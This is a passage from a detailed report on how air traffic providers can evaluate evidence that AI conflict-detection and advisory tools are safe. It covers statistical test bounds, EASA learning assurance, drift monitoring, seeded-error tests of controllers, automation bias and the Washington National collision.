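- A definition may have shifted. The supplier may have counted only conflicts between aircraft in level flight, while the provider's controllers need warnings about climbing aircraft as well.
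- Something may be missing. A hazard in the log with no matching claim in the safety case is a gap however good the rest is.

The reviewer can also look for a counterexample, which is often quicker. If the tool misses several conflicts in one day of the provider's own recorded traffic, those misses seriously weaken the argument about similar airspaces. It helps to write down beforehand what result would show the claim to be false, because the people who wrote the safety case were looking for support, and some claims are too vague for any result to count against them.

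### Learning assurance

Engineers usually develop safety-related software in a V-shaped process. They work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests that match each level of requirement. With a learned model, they cannot trace requirements down to the lowest level, because the model has no hand-written code.

EASA's approach is learning assurance, a set of objectives meant to show that a trained model performs well enough, generalises to unseen data, and stays reliable when its inputs are disturbed. The process is W-shaped, with two rounds of development and verification. In the first, developers work from the requirements through data preparation to training, then verify the trained model. In the second, they install the model on the operational system, verify the installed version, and check it against the original requirements. The second verification is needed because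 converting a model to run on different hardware can change its output.

The developer trains the model on a training set, uses a validation set to choose between versions, and measures the final result on a test set. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to have no data point in common with the other two. A developer can meet that condition and still get a score that overstates the model's performance. Radar reports in Bluebird's data arrive every six seconds, so if the developer assigns them to sets at random, a test point may come just six seconds before or after a training point from the same flight, and the model can score well by memorising the flight. A checker should ask whether the developer separated the sets by flight or, better, by day.

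EASA also wants the developer to write requirements for the data and to make every step from source to finished data set reproducible. Cleaning can damage the data in ways that nobody can see afterwards. Keane and colleagues describe how two aircraft that share a callsign by mistake can look like one aircraft moving at an impossible speed, so an automatic filter might delete good data. In another common error, the system records the instruction "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would teach a model that pilots are slow to obey. The team cannot listen to every radio recording, so it uses the radar data to measure how long each aircraft waited and reclassifies the instruction.

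One method in EASA's guidance for checking whether the data cover the whole operational domain is to divide the domain into cells, one for each combination of conditions, and count the data points in each. With ten parameters and five ranges for each, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, cells. Bluebird has an unusually large collection of data, with records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, but that would average only about two flights per cell. Many cells would be empty. Some of those would represent combinations that cannot occur, and only an expert could say which.

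### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods of meeting its objectives. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested the methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing controllers' radio instructions, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. Their results, published in *MLEAP* in May 2024, are mixed.

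The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the tools it tested could isolate even some of them. The tools helped to structure an assessment, but their output was imprecise and experts had to interpret it carefully. The experiments on speech data gave no useful results. Measuring how much of reality a data set covers is fundamentally difficult because the assessor needs to know the full extent of reality. A developer also has to include extra examples of rare events so that the model can learn them, which makes the data less representative of normal traffic.

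The team tested mathematical bounds on generalisation, which limit how much worse a model could do on new data than on its training data. The bounds were tight enough for networks of moderate size to add confidence that test performance would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep neural networks, the type behind most recent progress in AI. Even a good bound rests on assumptions about the data, so it cannot make up for data that doesn't cover the domain.

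Most of the robustness properties that analysts can verify are local. For example, an analyst may be able to prove that moving an aircraft by a tenth of a mile in one particular encounter cannot cancel the warning. That proof does not cover all other encounters, except for some models with very few inputs. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining such proofs with statistical tests and trials in realistic conditions, because each method has different weaknesses.

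They also found a large gap between test scores and what users need. The target for the speech system was a word error rate of 10 per cent. An instruction to climb to flight level three five zero loses its meaning if the system gets one digit wrong, yet the error rate treats that mistake the same as a missed "good morning". A checker should therefore ask for the errors themselves as well as the rate. For example, a conflict detector that is right 95 per cent of the time could make its errors across all traffic or mainly with aircraft descending through busy levels.

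General methods do not yet exist for certifying completeness or proving that a large model is robust, so a checker should not expect a supplier to do either. The checker can still expect the supplier to show which methods it used, what reasons it had for choosing them before it saw the results, and which questions they left open. Much of the evidence must therefore come from testing.

### What a test without failures can prove

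Suppose the tool has a probability p of failing on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

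Ten thousand trials without a failure support only the claim that the tool fails no more than about 3 times in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show it. A tool that averages two failures in 10,000 trials would still complete this test without a failure about one time in seven. To support a rate of one in a million, the supplier would need three million trials without a failure.

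Any failures raise the bound, to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two. If a supplier reports two missed conflicts in 5,000, the test does not show that the tool meets a limit of one per 1,000. The observed rate is 0.4 per 1,000, but the upper bound is about 1.3 per 1,000.

All of this depends on counting trials correctly. With a radar update every six seconds, a ten-minute encounter between two aircraft provides 100 updates. A supplier who counts each update as a trial can reach 10,000 trials with only 100 encounters. The updates within an encounter are nearly identical, so the realistic bound is closer to 3 in 100 than to 3 in 10,000.

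The trials must also be representative. If storms affect 2 per cent of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 encounters will include about 200 in storms. If the system fails in none of those, the upper bound on its failure rate in storms is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. If the supplier tested only in fine weather, the trials provide no evidence about performance in storms, however many trials there were.

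A supplier can also get a misleading pass through repeated attempts. Suppose it develops 20 versions of a model that all fall short of the requirements, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing its own fresh test. The chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. A report on the passing version alone would look the same as a report on a good model, so the checker needs the record of every training run and every test.

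A missed warning from the conflict-detection tool leads to a collision only if the controller also misses the conflict and the later alarms and the pilots fail to prevent it. If the tool were the only protection, no realistic amount of testing could justify using it near aircraft. Because there are other protections, the provider can accept a weaker bound for the tool if it has separate evidence for them, including tests of how controllers work with the tool. However, it cannot multiply the failure rates as if they were independent, because the same confusing traffic may cause both the tool and the controller to miss a conflict.

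### What simulation adds

Simulation can supply many more encounters than occur in a sector in a year, and can include dangerous ones without risk. It also lets engineers repeat a scenario with one thing changed, such as the wind. Bluebird's digital twin can use a large language model to write new traffic scenarios with a specified number of aircraft and conflicts, which helps cover situations that are rare in recorded data.

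Extra runs are not automatically independent trials. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes how the project reproduced 31 exercises from the NATS training course. If a developer made 10,000 test runs by slightly altering those exercises, the runs would still cover only 31 basic problems. Simulation also does not settle whether the traffic is representative, because someone has to choose the scenarios or the rules that generate them. And if the simulator and the conflict-detection tool use the same model of how aircraft climb, both will contain the same errors and appear to agree.

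The simulator also needs testing. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) compared the twin with the college's own simulators on three examination exercises. The researchers gave both the same instructions and measured how much each aircraft's position differed between them. The average horizontal error was between 0.17 and 0.26 nautical miles. Depending on the exercise, between 92 and 100 per cent of aircraft stayed within the team's limits of 2.5 miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically. The researchers checked the others by hand to make sure that the errors had not created or removed a conflict.

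Instructors suggested those limits because smaller errors were unlikely to change the conflicts in the exercises. The limits are too loose for judging a close call, because two aircraft each 2.5 miles out of place in opposite directions change the gap between them by five miles, the whole separation minimum. The comparison was with another simulator, so it shows that the twin reproduces the college's exercises but not how well either simulator matches real aircraft.

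### Project Bluebird's examination of AI agents

Carvell and colleagues used these exercises to give AI agents an adapted version of the examination that NATS sets for trainee controllers. Trainees take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector. The college keeps the examination exercises hidden from trainees, and the researchers also hid them from the agents. Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute runs while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then judged the reports together. The examination covered safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but not radio communication or human factors.

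Both agents were prototypes. Hawk follows rules its developers drew from controller interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight paths that meets its safety constraints. Neither is a learned model of the kind that EASA's learning assurance covers, so the results are evidence about a testing method rather than about machine learning.

| Agent and date | Graded satisfactory | Graded unsatisfactory |
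|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling technique and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four areas |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling technique, planning and coordination | Safety |

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessors' comments record no loss of separation by either. An automatic score that counted such losses would have been perfect. The agents failed because the college teaches controllers to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds slowly or the controller can give no further instruction. The assessor found that Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and failed to ensure separation six times. The aircraft stayed apart only because events went as Hawk had predicted.

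Three runs would have been far too few to support a claim of safety in any case. The 3/n approximation does not work for so few, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63 per cent on the failure rate after three clean runs. An agent that lost separation in more than half its runs could have produced the same record by luck. Three runs can be enough for an expert to spot a dangerous habit, but not to rule out a rare failure.

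Expert judgements vary. To measure this, the team had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 scenarios, some with human trainees and some with agents. The average correlation between instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Instructors were about as consistent on agents as on people. This is far better than chance, but instructors can still grade the same run differently, so a provider that uses such an examination as evidence should have more than one person grade each run.

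Hawk's better grades in August may reflect better control in general or a better fit to the three exercises used in January. The paper describes only three examination exercises, so the August round probably reused them. By August, the developers had changed Hawk in response to the assessors' comments on those exercises. Testing Hawk on new exercises would distinguish the two explanations.

### From the simulator to the control room

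A tool that passes in simulation can still fail when engineers connect it to live systems, because the information available is different. For past flights, Bluebird can use wind data that forecasters refined after the event, while a live system has only the forecast. Keane and colleagues say the effect of this difference on accuracy still needs assessment. A conflict detector that the supplier tested with refined winds would appear more accurate in the test report than in live use.

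The safest integration test is a shadow trial, in which the tool receives live traffic data but nobody controlling aircraft sees or uses its output. Engineers can check whether data arrive on time, whether the tool recovers from a lost radar feed, and how its predictions compare with what the aircraft did. Bluebird has gained access to a live data feed and plans such a trial. The checker should ask about unplanned events as well as average accuracy, because a month without failures provides little evidence that the tool can recover from one.

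Service experience could eventually provide better evidence than any trial, but there is little of it. Stroeve and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no AI system with even a medium level of automation was active in aviation operations. Providers that use simpler forecasting tools have records of how well those tools performed, but those records do not show how a tool that selects actions would behave.

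### Auditing the log by sample

Once the tool is in service, it should log each warning with the time, the aircraft, the software version and what the controller did. An auditor cannot read every entry, but the formula for failure-free tests also gives the number to read.

Suppose 2 per cent of log entries are defective because, for example, the version number is missing or the recorded response does not match the radar replay. The chance that a randomly chosen entry is sound is 0.98, so the chance that 149 entries are all sound is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or 4.9 per cent. A random sample of 149 therefore has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one defective entry, whether the log has 20,000 entries or two million.

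If the auditor finds no defects, the audit supports the claim that fewer than about 2 per cent of entries are defective, but it does not show that the log is free of defects. If only one entry in 1,000 is defective, a sample of 149 will miss the problem 86 per cent of the time. For a defect that could hide a serious hazard, the auditor should search the whole log automatically if possible, and sample only for defects that require human judgement.

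The auditor must select log entries at random. If every defect comes from one bad week in a log that covers 50 weeks, 149 entries drawn at random from the whole log still have a 95 per cent chance of revealing a defect. An auditor who picks one week and reads 149 entries from it has only a 2 per cent chance. Letting the operations manager supply "typical" entries is even worse.

The auditor also has to recognise the defects in the sample. An auditor who notices only half of them needs about twice as many entries, 299, for the same confidence. Sampling the log cannot reveal entries that the tool never made. To look for those, the auditor should choose encounters at random from the radar recordings and check whether the log contains each warning that the tool should have given.

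### Which version the evidence describes

Evidence applies only to the version of the tool that produced it. The version includes the trained model, the surrounding software, the alarm settings and the format of the incoming data, because a change to any of these can change the output. EASA advises strict version control so that only tested and approved models are used in operations. An auditor can check that the installed version is the tested one by comparing a digital fingerprint of the installed files with the one in the test report. If the report has no fingerprint, the auditor has to rely on the supplier's statement that the versions match.

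Frequent updates prevent a service record from building up. If a provider's sectors produce 500 conflicts a week, the tool needs six weeks without a miss to support a miss rate of one in 1,000. A supplier that retrained the model every month would restart the count before the six weeks were up. The provider could argue that the new version is similar enough for the old evidence to still apply, but it would have to show this, for instance by running both versions on the same traffic and examining every difference.

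Rerunning the original tests after each update helps catch new faults, but those tests lose value as developers learn what is in them. Traffic recorded after the supplier finished training makes a better test because the model cannot have learned from it. Models that keep learning in service would have no fixed version to test. EASA told Halldale that its proposed framework sets initial limits on such learning and on how critical an AI system may be.

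### Monitoring for drift

Drift can make evidence out of date even if the supplier never changes the tool. Monitoring can check the inputs, the errors or both for drift.

Errors are the more direct measure, but serious ones are rare. With 500 conflicts a week and a miss rate of one in 1,000, the provider would expect ten misses in 20 weeks, or 20 if the rate doubled. If it investigated whenever there were 16 or more misses in that period, it would have about an 84 per cent chance of noticing the doubling and about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing had changed. Even with a sensible limit, the provider would therefore need about five months to detect that the miss rate had doubled.

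Controllers' interventions can also hide some of the tool's errors. When the tool warns of a conflict and the controller turns one of the aircraft, nobody can observe whether the two would have come too close, so a false warning may go undetected. If the tool misses a conflict and the controller resolves it early, the radar shows two aircraft passing safely. Analysts can estimate what would have happened by simulating the flights without the controller's instruction, but the estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

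Prediction errors give a faster signal than missed conflicts, which occur only once every two weeks. The conflict detector predicts a path for every aircraft, and if an aircraft receives no new instructions, the provider can compare its predicted and actual paths within 15 minutes. This produces thousands of measurements a day. A larger average error is a good reason to check whether the tool is missing more conflicts, though it does not prove that it is.

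Input monitoring can be faster still, because it does not need to wait for an outcome. Keane and colleagues propose drawing boundaries around clusters in the model's training data and alerting the AI agents when live data fall outside them. They would also raise a warning when live data arrive too late. These checks would catch a new aircraft type or a broken feed immediately. They would miss a change in how pilots respond to a familiar instruction, because each input would look normal, so a provider also needs to monitor errors.

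### What secrecy removes

If a supplier refuses to open its records, the effect on the evidence depends on which ones it withholds.

Without the training data, a checker can't confirm that the supplier kept the test data separate, or see which airports and seasons are missing. The provider can avoid the first problem by running its own test of the tool on traffic from after the training date. This test needs no access to the inside of the model, and if the supplier has frozen the version, the 3/n bound applies as usual. The second problem is harder because the provider can only test the conditions it thinks of, and might miss a gap that it could have found in the training data.

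Secrecy about past failures does more harm. A supplier that hides unsuccessful versions removes the only way to tell whether a model passed its tests because it is good or by chance. A supplier that changes the model remotely without notice can make every earlier result irrelevant, and the provider cannot fully compensate with its own testing, since the tool could change again the next day. EASA suggests that authorities ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. For an AI tool, they should be able to review the list of versions and failed tests directly, because it reveals little about how the model works.

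NATS does not publish its examination exercises, partly because they are its property. Keeping them secret also protects the evidence, because developers who had the exercises could tune an agent to pass. But outsiders cannot repeat Bluebird's tests without them. The project plans to release an open sector with comparable exercises, which other researchers could use to check the method while the college keeps its own examination secret.

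## What evidence shows that human control works in practice

A provider that relies on controllers to catch nearly all of an AI tool's errors needs evidence that they can, just as it needs evidence for the software.

### Five conditions for effective control

A controller can correct a tool only if the controller has enough information to see that it is wrong, enough time to act, the skill to find a better answer, the authority to use it, and a reason to disagree. An auditor can test each of these conditions.

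Controllers need to see any information that would show the tool is wrong. Some experimental displays hide details of aircraft that the software classifies as irrelevant. This reduces clutter, but if the classification is wrong, it also hides the evidence of the error. An auditor can test for this by showing experienced controllers a frozen display with a wrong recommendation and asking them, with no time limit, what is wrong. If they can't tell, being more vigilant on shift won't help them catch such errors.

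Time is harder to judge, because people vary in how quickly they notice a problem. In a 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues, expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events. The study is cited in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* by Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. An airliner on final approach at 140 knots covers about half a mile in 14 seconds and nearly eight miles in 204. A provider should therefore measure the time from when the tool goes wrong to when the aircraft starts to turn, in busy simulated traffic. It should compare the slower results with the time available, because an average would hide them.

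The provider can test a controller's skill by switching the tool off in the simulator and asking the controller to handle the same traffic alone. Recognising that a recommended turn is bad is easier than devising a good one with a minute left.

Controllers have authority over a tool if they may reject its recommendations without asking anyone and the system makes this easy. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié and Kebir, 2026) used workshops with expert controllers to work out which tasks automation may take over, when control may pass back, and how far ahead the display should show the system's planned actions. The resulting design limits automation to supporting functions and shows who is responsible for each task. An auditor can check a working tool by trying to reject its output at every stage and timing each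 attempt. If accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a reason from a long menu, the design favours acceptance. The auditor should also ask controllers what happened after their last override.

A controller who has seen 2,000 good recommendations in a row, and would fall behind by checking the next one, has little reason to disagree with it. Evaluators can test for this by planting wrong recommendations in an ordinary simulator session and comparing the share that controllers catch with the share they catch in the frozen-display exercise. If controllers find 95 per cent of the faults when asked to look for them but only 60 per cent while working traffic, the main problem is probably time or attention, since they evidently have the information they need.

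All five conditions have to hold at the same moment. If each held 95 per cent of the time and they were independent, all five would hold only 77 per cent of the time. In practice they are not independent, because heavy traffic reduces both time and attention. Lanzi and colleagues point out that this makes fault trees, diagrams that combine the probabilities of separate failures, unsuitable for analysing human performance. A provider can test the conditions separately to find the weak one, but it needs to test them together to estimate how often control works.

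### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists have studied for decades why people fail to correct automated systems. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and distinguished two overlapping problems, complacency and bias.

Complacency means monitoring a system too little. It occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias means relying on an aid's output in place of one's own search and judgement. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the aid gave no warning, as when a controller overlooks a conflict because the display showed no alert. It also leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it.

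Experts are susceptible to both problems. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. A provider is therefore unlikely to fix much by reminding controllers to stay alert after a poor test result.

Complacency can also be a sensible use of attention most of the time. If a tool gives one wrong recommendation in 1,000 and a proper check takes ten seconds, a controller who checks every recommendation will spend nearly three hours checking for each error found. If the provider has assumed that controllers do this, it should be able to show how their workload leaves time for it.

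### Experiments with controllers and AI advice

There is little direct evidence on how controllers handle wrong AI advice. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the tools in use predict flight paths and identify conflicts but don't suggest how to resolve them, so providers have few operational records of controllers accepting or rejecting such suggestions. Most of the evidence comes from simulators.

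One of the most relevant experiments gave professional controllers automated aids that later malfunctioned. Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, recruited 20 controllers at the French civil aviation school ENAC and analysed data from 17. Each worked a busy high-altitude sector for 24 minutes, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at a time. For the first eight minutes they had aids that included a conflict solver, which adjusted aircraft speeds by itself. For the next eight they had only ordinary equipment. For the last eight the aids returned with faults, so the solver marked some aircraft as managed when it had done nothing about the conflict.

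The three phases did not differ significantly in the controllers' ratings of their own work, an expert observer's ratings, or a combined performance index. This is only weak evidence that the controllers coped well with the faults, because with 17 people a real decline could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The faulty phase also always came last, so practice and fatigue may have affected performance in it. The results do not include how many of the false "managed" marks the controllers noticed.

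The index divides the expert's rating of a controller by the controller's own rating, then multiplies the result by the controller's speed in answering a pop-up question. A controller who is rated 2 out of 5 by the expert and rates himself 1 therefore scores twice as high as an equally fast controller whose ratings are both 5. A provider should not accept such an index as evidence that controllers can catch errors.

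*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) examines whether controllers can understand what an AI agent is doing. Controllers commented aloud while watching Project Bluebird's two prototype agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. The display marked which other aircraft each agent was taking into account, and for Falcon it also drew the planned paths. This helped controllers diagnose mistakes, such as when Hawk treated a slower aircraft as a risk to a faster one behind it, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots, or one mile every five minutes. Falcon's display gave controllers more to judge, but one comment was that it was "a lot to interpret".

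The controllers' trust depended mainly on whether the agents controlled traffic to a professional standard, and it fell when they saw the agents repeat a poor technique. These results are preliminary, and the controllers were watching rather than working. The findings suggest that a good display can give controllers the information they need, but not that a busy controller would have time to use it.

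Trials of trust and usefulness leave a similar gap. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes a test of how controllers interact with and trust explainable AI in a simulated remote tower. Unmanned Airspace reported that in the JARVIS trial of conflict advice, eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, worked both with and without advice from a model trained on real controllers' decisions. Comparing those conditions can show whether good advice helps, but researchers would have to give controllers bad advice to learn whether they reject it.

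Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured how people respond when automation misses a conflict, though with 204 university students in a simplified simulation. Half the students had an aid that highlighted aircraft at the same level on converging paths but left the decision to them. The other half had a system that resolved conflicts by itself. Both aids failed on the same six of 30 conflicts.

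The two groups resolved about the same share of the missed conflicts, but students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer on average. In that time, two jets flying head-on at cruising speed would get more than three miles closer. Students were also less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they reported a higher workload than their own average. The odds fell by a factor of about 1.75 for each extra point on a ten-point scale.

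Trust was a less consistent predictor of performance. Students who trusted the automation more than they usually did were more likely to resolve the conflicts it missed, but an earlier study by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down. If the signs of trouble differ from one study to the next, automation that adjusts to the controller's condition may take over or hand back tasks at the wrong time. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes one project of this kind, CODA, an early-stage digital assistant meant to divide tasks between controller and machine as circumstances change.

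*Beyond Recommendations* (2024), an experiment with pilots, comes closest to a test of bad advice. The pilots had to choose where to land, and in one scenario the AI recommended Hanover without considering the heavy traffic there. One of the eight pilots without AI chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with six, four and three pilots in three other groups of eight, each with a different version of the AI. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as six against one would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time, by the study's one-sided test. For four and three, the figures are about 14 and 28 per cent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one version misled pilots, but only suggestive evidence about the other two.

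### Why most alerts can be false

People also lose their reason to act on a tool's warnings when most of them are false, which can happen even with a very accurate tool. Suppose a conflict-detection tool examines 100,000 pairs of aircraft, ten of which are in real conflict. If it detects 99 per cent of real conflicts and gives a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of the other pairs, it will produce about 100 false alarms and about ten correct warnings.

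- Real conflicts detected: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.001 = about 100
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.9 ÷ 109.9 = about 9 per cent

A controller who dismissed every alert would be right about ten times out of eleven, because safe pairs of aircraft outnumber conflicts by about 10,000 to one and the tool wrongly flags about 0.1 per cent of the safe pairs. Detecting every conflict would barely change the share of alerts that are real. To make half of them real, the supplier would have to cut the false alarm rate tenfold, to about 0.01 per cent. The provider should therefore ask what share of alerts is expected to be real in its own traffic, as well as the tool's sensitivity and false alarm rate.

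The absence of an alert is more reliable in this example, since only about one in a million aircraft pairs without an alert is in conflict. That reliability also encourages controllers to stop looking for conflicts.

Conventional conflict alerts have a similar problem. Homendy cites a 2007 study in which Allendoerfer and colleagues analysed 607 alerts from 22 US facilities and estimated that 81 to 87 per cent were nuisance alerts. Controllers at the facilities that handle traffic near airports did not respond to 44 per cent of their alerts. None of the alerts without a response involved an operational error. Many were brief, and either the controller had already solved the problem or it resolved itself. When controllers did act, they usually did so before the alert began. However, frequent nuisance alerts could make controllers slower to respond to a critical one.

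### The conflict alert at Washington National

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The tower had a conventional conflict alert with no AI. It sounded about 26 seconds before the collision, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

Controllers told investigators that they heard such alerts "often", including for aircraft on diverging paths and for conflicts they had already dealt with. In the half hour before the collision, alert tones were audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions, though some alerts lasted through several transmissions. Radar replays of the last 18 minutes show five separate alerts.

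The system uses three algorithms to look for different kinds of conflict, but it gives the same sound and flashing letters for all of them, so the controller has to work out how serious each alert is. On that evening the controller was also responsible for both helicopters and airliners, with 12 aircraft on frequency about 90 seconds before the collision.

The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter when the alert began. About six seconds later, he asked the army crew whether they could see the airliner. Three seconds after that, he told them to pass behind it, but someone in the army helicopter pressed a microphone key and blocked most of the instruction. The crew replied that they had the aircraft in sight and asked to keep clear of it themselves, and the controller approved.

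Six seconds is fast compared with the detection times Crutchfield and colleagues measured, so this controller would have done well on a test of reaction time alone. But he lacked reliable information about what the crew had seen and heard, and he had little time for a second attempt. The organisational causes of the accident go back much further, but these last seconds show why a provider should test both whether the controller notices the alert and whether the controller's response reaches the aircraft and works.

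The NTSB concluded that signals showing how severe a conflict is would reduce controllers' mental load and probably speed up their response to the most critical alerts. It recommended that the FAA add such signals. An FAA manager had testified that different colours or sounds were already possible. A more urgent signal might have prompted the controller to order an immediate turn.

### Planting wrong recommendations

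In a seeded-error test, assessors plant wrong recommendations among sound ones and count how many of the wrong ones controllers reject. Assessors must run the test in a simulator because planting errors in live traffic would be unsafe. The test directly measures the share of planted errors that controllers catch, which questionnaires and ordinary logs cannot do.

Suppose a group of controllers catches 45 of 50 planted errors, or 90 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably consistent with that result, runs from about 78 to 97 per cent. The result is therefore not enough to support a safety case that assumes a catch rate of at least 85 per cent. If the group caught 180 of 200, also 90 per cent, the interval would narrow to about 85 to 94 per cent, which would be just enough.

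This uncertainty affects the rest of the safety case. If the tool gives one wrong recommendation in 1,000 and controllers catch 90 per cent of them, one in 10,000 recommendations is wrong and gets past them. Across the interval for 45 out of 50, that rate could be anywhere from about one in 4,500 to about one in 30,000.

The calculation treats the 50 errors as independent. If ten controllers faced five errors each, and one missed all five while the others missed none, the average of 90 per cent would not describe any of them. An average can also hide differences between types of error. If all five misses were wrong climbs, the provider has found a specific weakness that a better display might fix. Assessors should therefore report results by controller and by type of error before they report an average.

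A high catch rate also means little unless the provider knows how many sound recommendations controllers rejected. A controller who rejects everything will catch all 50 errors. If the test included 950 sound recommendations and controllers with a high catch rate rejected only 19 of them (2 per cent), the provider would know that they were telling good advice from bad.

Assessors need to agree beforehand on which recommendations are wrong, because some are inelegant but not wrong. They could have several instructors independently score each recommendation on the four-grade scale that Carvell and colleagues used, which runs from "fully achieved" to "not achieved". The planted errors should be recommendations that nearly all the instructors gave the lowest grade. Borderline cases could form a separate test of judgement.

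The frequency of errors is the hardest part of the test to make realistic. Controllers who meet a bad recommendation every few minutes will expect another, so the test may overstate how well they catch errors. The students in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues saw the automation fail on one conflict in five, far more often than any usable tool would. But rarer errors require longer tests. If a controller receives 40 recommendations an hour, planting 50 errors takes 12.5 hours of simulator time at a rate of one in ten, and 125 hours at one in 100. A provider could run most of the test at the higher rate and a smaller part at the lower rate, to estimate how much vigilance drops when errors are rare.

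### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of recommendations that controllers reject. Providers often have this rate long before they have a seeded-error test, because the tool logs it automatically. In the example below, two control rooms have the same override rate, but only one has effective control.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
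| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 95 | 2 |
| Sound ones overridden | 105 | 198 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of wrong ones caught | 95% | 2% |

The controllers in Room B could have got their result by rejecting recommendations at random. Changes in the rejection rate are also ambiguous. A fall may mean that the supplier improved the tool or that controllers stopped checking it. A rise may mean drift, a group of new staff, or a controller who prefers wider gaps than the tool recommends. Setting a target for the rate would make this problem worse, because controllers could meet it without catching any more errors.

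An auditor can tell the two rooms apart with little work by reviewing the overrides first. In a random sample of 20 from each room, independent reviewers would find about ten justified overrides in Room A and probably none in Room B. The accepted recommendations need a larger sample because wrong ones are rarer among them. In a random sample of 300 from Room B, reviewers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that the controller should have rejected.

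The log may also record how long each decision took. If a recommendation takes four seconds to read and controllers typically accept it after one second, they cannot be checking it properly. Slow acceptance is weaker evidence of checking, because the controller may have been busy with something else.

### The case for human decision authority

Unions that represent controllers and pilots generally want a person to keep the final decision. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, has long held that the controller must remain the key element of the system and an active user of its automation. One argument is that people can use information that a tool lacks, as when the pilots ruled out Hanover because of its traffic. A controller may also hear confusion in a pilot's voice or know that a neighbouring sector is short of staff. The other argument is that it is only fair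 to let controllers refuse to give an instruction if they must answer for it.

Unions also have jobs to protect, but others without that interest reach the same conclusion. *Air traffic control isn't the place for AI, aviation CEO says* (Higgins, 2025) reports an aviation chief executive's view that people should "never really give the full reins to a computer".

Giving controllers nominal authority over an AI system may add little safety. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines cases in which people failed to notice or correct an AI system's errors, and traces the causes to users, technical design and organisations. In its Tesla case, part of the problem was that drivers misunderstood what the system could do. If a controller has 20 seconds to decide and no independent information, the right to say no will rarely change the outcome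 and may mainly ensure that the controller takes the blame.

This reply is right about authority on its own, but it does not justify taking authority away. Even in the worst group in *Beyond Recommendations*, two of the eight pilots avoided the trap, and none would have without a human decision. A union that wins final authority for its members should also bargain for the staffing, displays and practice that let them use it.

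If tests show that controllers accept nearly all of a tool's recommendations, the provider should fix the problem. Until it does, it should assess the tool's safety as if every recommendation took effect without a check, whatever level of automation the supplier has declared.

### Loss of skill

Controllers who let a tool find conflicts for them get less practice at finding conflicts themselves. AVI-GO's *Aviation Study Warns Automation in Air Traffic Control Is Outpacing Safety Regulation* summarises a doctoral study that found automation bias and skill erosion among controllers in seven countries. This second-hand news brief is weak evidence, and a provider cannot use it to estimate how much skill its own staff have lost. In an experiment by Borghini and colleagues, controllers showed no significant decline when the aids were removed, but they had used the aids for only eight minutes, so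 the result does not settle whether relying on them erodes skill.

A provider can measure how much skill controllers lose if it starts testing them before the tool arrives. Each controller works a set of simulator exercises without the tool, then works comparable ones every six months, also without it. The assessors should record whether and how early controllers find each conflict. Controllers who found conflicts six minutes ahead at the start and four minutes ahead a year later may still keep every aircraft apart, but they have lost a third of the time they had to resolve them. Results from similar sectors still without the tool would help rule out other causes, such as heavier traffic. Controllers who trained with the tool from the beginning have no earlier score, so the provider has to compare them with previous trainees at the same stage.

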